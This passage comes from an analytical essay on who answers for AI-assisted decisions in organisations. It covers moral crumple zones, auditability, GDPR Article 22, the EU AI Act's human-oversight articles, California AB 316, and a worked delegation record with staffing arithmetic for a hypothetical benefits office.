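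This last finding is a problem for the principle that accountability requires understanding. An employer could comply with the principle by training loan officers to explain decisions fluently, but this might make them less willing to question a refusal. Explaining a decision to a customer protects her only if the person explaining it can do something when the explanation turns out to be bad.

### One name or many

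Management advisers often respond to these problems by telling firms to name a person who will answer for the decisions. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether governance that treats AI agents as autonomous decision-makers will fail. SmarterArticles reports that 72% of the 29 who answered agreed, 17% disagreed and the rest were neutral. Amit Shah, who runs a technology company, said that calling agents autonomous allows "blame laundering with better vocabulary". Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo thought the label was unsuitable for high-stakes decisions but might be fine elsewhere.

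The result reflects what 21 invited experts believe, not how often such governance fails. The accompanying recommendations are more useful, partly because they conflict. One is to name a human who is accountable for every decision. Another is to govern the whole system, including the developers who built it and the firm that uses it. A firm can name someone in an afternoon, but changing what developers and suppliers are responsible for takes negotiation. If the firm only names someone, it may have chosen its crumple zone in advance, meaning the person who will be blamed for failures they had little control over.

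MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* proposes "narrative responsibility", in which an organisation reconstructs the story behind a failure and shares responsibility for it across teams instead of looking for one culprit. This would have been a better way to learn from the Uber crash than a trial of the driver. But it would not be enough for the dead woman's family, who also need someone who is obliged to answer to them.

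The two approaches are compatible if the firm separates replying from being to blame, as Kiener does. The named person can then take the complaint and get answers from everyone involved, which is what the injured child's mother needed someone to do in Porter's example. That person has to be senior enough to question the people who bought the system, which a loan officer is not.

### From accountability to auditability

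Heilbrunn argues that firms are substituting auditability, the ability to reconstruct every decision, for accountability. They archive the data, record which version of the model ran and time-stamp each human approval. An auditor can then confirm that everyone followed the procedure, but neither the records nor the audit shows that anybody thought the decision was right or would defend it.

Heilbrunn's account of how this happens draws on two twentieth-century philosophers. Günther Anders thought people had become able to make things whose effects they could not imagine, and Heilbrunn applies this to a bank where no one fully understands the credit decisions everyone helps to produce. He takes the idea that procedure can replace judgment from Hannah Arendt, who wrote about officials who stopped thinking about what their orders meant. In one of his examples, a manager marks an employee as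 underperforming because a dashboard recommends it. When someone challenges her, she cites the indicators and gives no view of her own.

Heilbrunn also claims that the better organisations become at auditing decisions, the harder it is to find anyone who can answer for them. He offers examples and philosophical argument but no measurements, and records can also help people answer for decisions. Without records, the employer in Jankov and Piernot's example could not tell a rejected applicant what had happened. Records become a problem when an organisation treats keeping them as a substitute for answering for the decision. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* suggests that organisations might do this because they adopt responsible-AI practices to manage legal and reputational risk. A complete file is a good defence in court whether or not the decision was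 fair.

Involving people late can also give a false impression of oversight. Stuff (2026) points out that people described as "in the loop" often become involved only after the system has acted, when a customer complains or a price looks wrong. Their intervention is then recorded as oversight. Correcting a mistake is valuable, but a person who sees only the cases that produce complaints has no influence over the rest.

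A firm can test whether it has more than an audit trail by taking a decision from last month, asking who would defend it, and showing that person the whole file. She should be able to judge the decision itself, not just confirm that everyone followed the procedure, and the firm should be able to change it if she says it was wrong.

### What the law requires of the human

European law already requires human involvement in some decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts significant decisions about a person that are made solely by automated means. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can insist on human intervention, give their view and contest the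 decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 of the GDPR to decisions that involved more than one company. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated people's scores, and lenders used them in deciding whether to lend. The agency could say it made no decisions, while a lender could say that a person at the bank had made them. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Dividing the work between two companies therefore does not take a decision outside Article 22.

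Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act set more specific requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems, including AI that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also retain, for at least six months, any system logs it controls.

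Article 26 comes close to forbidding moral crumple zones, since a person without authority or support does not meet its terms. It does not specify how much time she should have for each case, though too little time could count as inadequate support. Under the original timetable, both articles apply to uses such as hiring and benefits from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed delaying these and other rules until December 2027 at the latest. Medsker and Virmani wrote in August 2026 that the proposal had pushed meaningful enforcement to 2027 or 2028. A benefits claimant in December 2026 would therefore do better to rely on Article 22.

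The AI Act's definitions also exclude software that only carries out rules people wrote, so a system like Robodebt would probably fall outside Articles 14 and 26. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply, because it concerns automated processing of any kind.

A California law, AB 316, has since 1 January 2026 prevented companies from defending themselves on the ground that their AI acted autonomously, according to Software Architecture Gathering's *Accountability, Agency, and the Humans Left Holding the Liability* (2026). A company can still argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. The law does not require anyone to review the AI's decisions, and leaves organisations to decide which precautions are worth taking. Some courts had reached a similar result without such a law. MIT Sloan reports that an airline lost a case in which it argued that its chatbot, which had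 misinformed a customer about its bereavement policy, was a separate actor.

Neither approach prevents the organisation from blaming its own staff. AB 316 lets the victim sue the company, but the company may then dismiss the employee who approved the decision. Article 26 is the better rule for protecting that employee, once it applies.

### A delegation record for a benefits office

An organisation could write much of this on one page before it starts using a system. For example, a hypothetical benefits office that receives 300 new housing claims a day might write the following record.

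| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Software checks each new claim and proposes payment or refusal |
| Purpose and standard | To pay people what the law entitles them to; a wrong refusal is worse than an overpayment of the same size |
| Authorised by | Director of benefits, 1 December 2026 |
| Limits | New claims only; the software may not stop or reduce a payment; a caseworker approves each decision before it takes effect |
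| Who can explain | The caseworker explains the individual decision; the head of policy explains the standard |
| Who can stop it | Any caseworker can hold a claim; the duty manager can switch the software off |
| Appeal | To a caseworker who did not handle the claim, then to the tribunal |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or sooner if the supplier changes the software |

The record is credible only if the office has enough reviewers. One person working eight hours without a break would have 96 seconds for each of the day's 300 claims. That might be long enough to confirm that a form has a signature, but not to read three months of bank statements and decide whether the software has interpreted them correctly. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the claims take 50 hours a day, so the office needs seven reviewers, and probably eight to cover leave and sickness. If it has only one, the statement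 that a caseworker approves each decision is untrue, and she is a crumple zone who takes the blame for errors she had no time to catch.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, describe the same problem in software development, where agents can write code faster than people can check it. The person with the authority to approve each change lacks the capacity to understand it. They argue that automated checks make this worse, and that organisations should assign responsibility for batches of decisions or for the whole system. They take the machine's speed as given. The benefits office could instead hire the seven reviewers or let claims wait, although waiting harms claimants too.

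The office could also change the limits. Suppose that on a typical day the software proposes 240 payments and 60 refusals. The office could let it make the payments and have people decide every refusal. Two reviewers at ten minutes a claim can handle 96 claims, enough for the 60 refusals and a random check of 36 payments. If a fault affects 2% of payments, a day's sample has a roughly even chance of including a faulty one, and a working week's samples have a better than 95% chance, though the reviewers still have to recognise it. Someone then answers for the batch of payments, as Romanchuk and Bondar suggest, and a person still answers for each refusal.

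A payment also has legal effects, so paying automatically would be a solely automated decision under Article 22. A European office would therefore need a law that authorises it. Most claimants probably would not object to prompt payment, but some would receive less than they should. The office should therefore tell claimants how it calculated the amount and let them ask a person to recalculate it.

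Suppose a bus driver complains about a refusal caused by unusual overtime in the month she applied. The caseworker who has to explain it sees only that her income was too high, but needs to know which months the software used and whether it treated the overtime as permanent. The record should therefore also list the evidence the office keeps for each claim: the facts the software used, the version that ran and the rule or threshold that led to the refusal.

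The power to switch the software off is also of limited use if the office has too few staff to work without it. If a claim takes half an hour without the software, 300 claims a day take 150 hours, which is the work of 19 people. An office that has kept only two reviewers would fall behind by nearly 270 claims on the first day. The duty manager would know this and might leave a faulty system running. The record should include a plan for the days after a shutdown, such as small emergency payments and an agreement to borrow staff from other offices.

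Finally, the director may leave in March. Her name would stay on the record until June, although she could no longer change anything. Her successor might never have considered whether a wrong refusal is worse than an overpayment. The delegation should end within, say, 30 days of her departure unless her successor renews it, and on the review date if nobody acts. Otherwise the easiest course is to let the software run, and eventually it is making decisions that nobody in charge has chosen to delegate.

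### Who the author is

Even the improved record leaves open who authored a refusal. Parliament wrote the law, the director chose how to weigh different mistakes, the supplier decided what would count as a complete claim, and a caseworker accepted the proposal. Walton requires that someone made each judgment, but different people can make different ones. The director can author the standard, and the caseworker can author its application to the bus driver.

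The supplier's definition is the hardest part of the standard to attribute. The director might examine it, find it reasonable and adopt it, much as the physician in Walton's example adopted the standards of her profession. But if the contract does not let her change the definition, she may approve it because she has no alternative. It would then be honest to record that she did not choose this part of the standard, and to let caseworkers depart from it. No one in the office would be the definition's author. That may be tolerable for a rule about file formats, but not for one about who counts as a member of a household.

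Before the director signs, the office could check whether she has really judged the standard by asking her to decide five difficult claims and explain how the standard applies to each. She might also find that she disagrees with the software on three of the five, which is better to discover before it handles 300 claims a day.

### Matching authority to blame

An organisation can correct a mismatch between authority and blame by giving the worker more authority or by moving the blame elsewhere. Lee and colleagues suggest that before installing a system, organisations ask where it will sit in the chain of decisions, who will then be accountable for its outputs, and what the affected workers will need. They recommend giving loan officers explanations that a customer could use, including what would have changed the result, and a way to correct a case when the software has missed something.

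Giving staff more authority to overrule software can make decisions worse. Bail judges mostly did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and a loan officer who can overrule the software freely might favour people who resemble him. A compromise is to let him pause the software's refusal and send it, with his reasons, to someone who must reply. He can then act on what he knows about a customer's bankruptcy without deciding alone. The bank also collects a list of circumstances that its software handles badly.

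When he can do neither, he should not take the blame. SmarterArticles mentions a proposal by a group at Harvard to sort AI agents as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves, so that liability falls on whoever actually controls the agent. In the bank, that is the executive who set the threshold for a loan. The comparison is less helpful when several people control the agent at once, as they did at PocketOS.

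Employees also need protection when they use the authority they have. A reviewer who holds 20 claims in a morning may miss her own target. If her manager counts closed claims but nobody counts wrong refusals, she takes a personal risk each time she does her job properly. The office could easily leave held claims out of her target.

### Evidence and power held by suppliers

Under the record's review clause, the office will look again if the supplier changes the software. This works only if the supplier tells the office about changes, and a small office has little power to demand that. The supplier may sell the same product to a thousand customers and update it every week. The office can test for changes without the supplier's help by running the same 50 old claims each Monday and comparing the results. A difference would show that something had changed, but not what or why.

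Research ICT Africa's *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* recommends making service providers liable, because they are often best placed to pay compensation. It also recommends requiring them to disclose source code so that people can trace the causes of a failure. Liability would give providers a reason to keep good records. For a model that has learned from data, the version history and inputs would be more useful than source code for tracing a failure.

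People have started to bring legal claims against suppliers directly. Software Architecture Gathering reports that Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers, faces a potential class action over 1.1 billion rejected applications. It adds that a new EU directive on product liability, which member states must implement by December 2026, treats software as a product. Under the directive, courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume its product was defective if it refuses. But the directive covers harms such as injury and property damage, not purely financial loss or discrimination alone, so it would not help someone who lost a job offer or a housing benefit.

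### Competition

Suppose a reviewer costs a firm $30 an hour. A ten-minute review of a job application then costs $5, and a 96-second review costs 80 cents. For a firm with 300 applications a day and 250 working days a year, the longer reviews cost $315,000 more a year. If they prevent one wrong rejection in every 50 applications, they save the firm money only if a wrong rejection costs it more than $210 on average. The average may well be lower, because few rejected applicants ever learn that they were rejected by mistake. The careful firm would then be at a disadvantage, though it might hire better people.

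Firms also take on agents without comparing costs. MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG's *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* found that suppliers were adding agents to products firms already used, so firms started using agents before working out how to manage them. BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (2025) gives figures from the same survey, which iAfrica says covered 2,102 executives in 116 countries. Only 10% said their organisations had given AI decision-making powers, but respondents expected this to reach 35% within three years. These answers depend on what each executive counted as a decision. They may also be too low, since an executive may not know that a product update has added an agent that makes decisions.

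Firms that pay for reviewers are at a disadvantage against those that don't. Rules can remove this disadvantage by requiring every firm to pay for them, and liability can remove it by making mistakes more expensive. Both need someone to detect violations. A regulator could send firms matched pairs of fictitious applications, so that rejected applicants wouldn't have to prove anything. Public offices have no competitors, but a finance ministry that has already budgeted for the savings can put similar pressure on them.

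### Lost skills

The two reviewers in the benefits office need to know how to decide a claim without the software. At first they will, because they used to do it. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, only about a third of the original caseworkers will remain after five years. Their replacements may have seen thousands of the software's proposals without ever deciding a claim unaided. A caseworker would still approve each refusal, as the office's record requires, but fewer and fewer caseworkers could tell when the software was wrong.

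Lee and colleagues heard two accounts of how this can happen. One doctor said the tools were too opaque to learn from during her training, and she started using them only after developing her own judgment in other ways. A worker at a chain where software assigned shifts and stations said there was now much less contact with the managers and colleagues workers used to ask for help. Two interviews cannot show how common this is, but they suggest that a workplace can lose both the practice and the conversations through which people learn.

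The office could have new caseworkers decide claims without the software for their first six months, and have everyone decide a few each week before seeing the software's proposal. This takes time that the software was supposed to save. But it also lets the office regularly compare human and machine decisions, which it needs to do anyway to check whether the software still works.

### Whether the rules work

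Hardoon (2026), in *The ‘human exception’ in AI governance*, criticises regulators for scrutinising algorithms while trusting the people who supervise them, and wants both to meet the same rigorous standards. This criticism applies to most of the remedies above. Heilbrunn, the MIT Sloan and BCG panel, and Lee and colleagues recommend changes to how organisations work, but none tested whether the changes reduce wrong decisions or unfair blame. The delegation record has not been tested in this way either. Working through a few invented cases can find gaps in it, but cannot show that offices using it will treat claimants better.

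A government with 30 benefits offices using the same software could test whether delegation records help. It could randomly assign ten offices to write the records, ten to write them and also hire enough reviewers, and ten to carry on as before. After six months, experienced caseworkers would decide a random sample of claims again, without knowing which office each came from or what the software had proposed. The number of appeals would be a misleading measure, because an office that explains how to appeal will probably receive more of them. The researchers should also look at what happened to staff after each serious mistake, and whether the person blamed could have prevented it. If the offices with records alone did no better than those that carried on as before, the government could drop the records and spend the money on reviewers.
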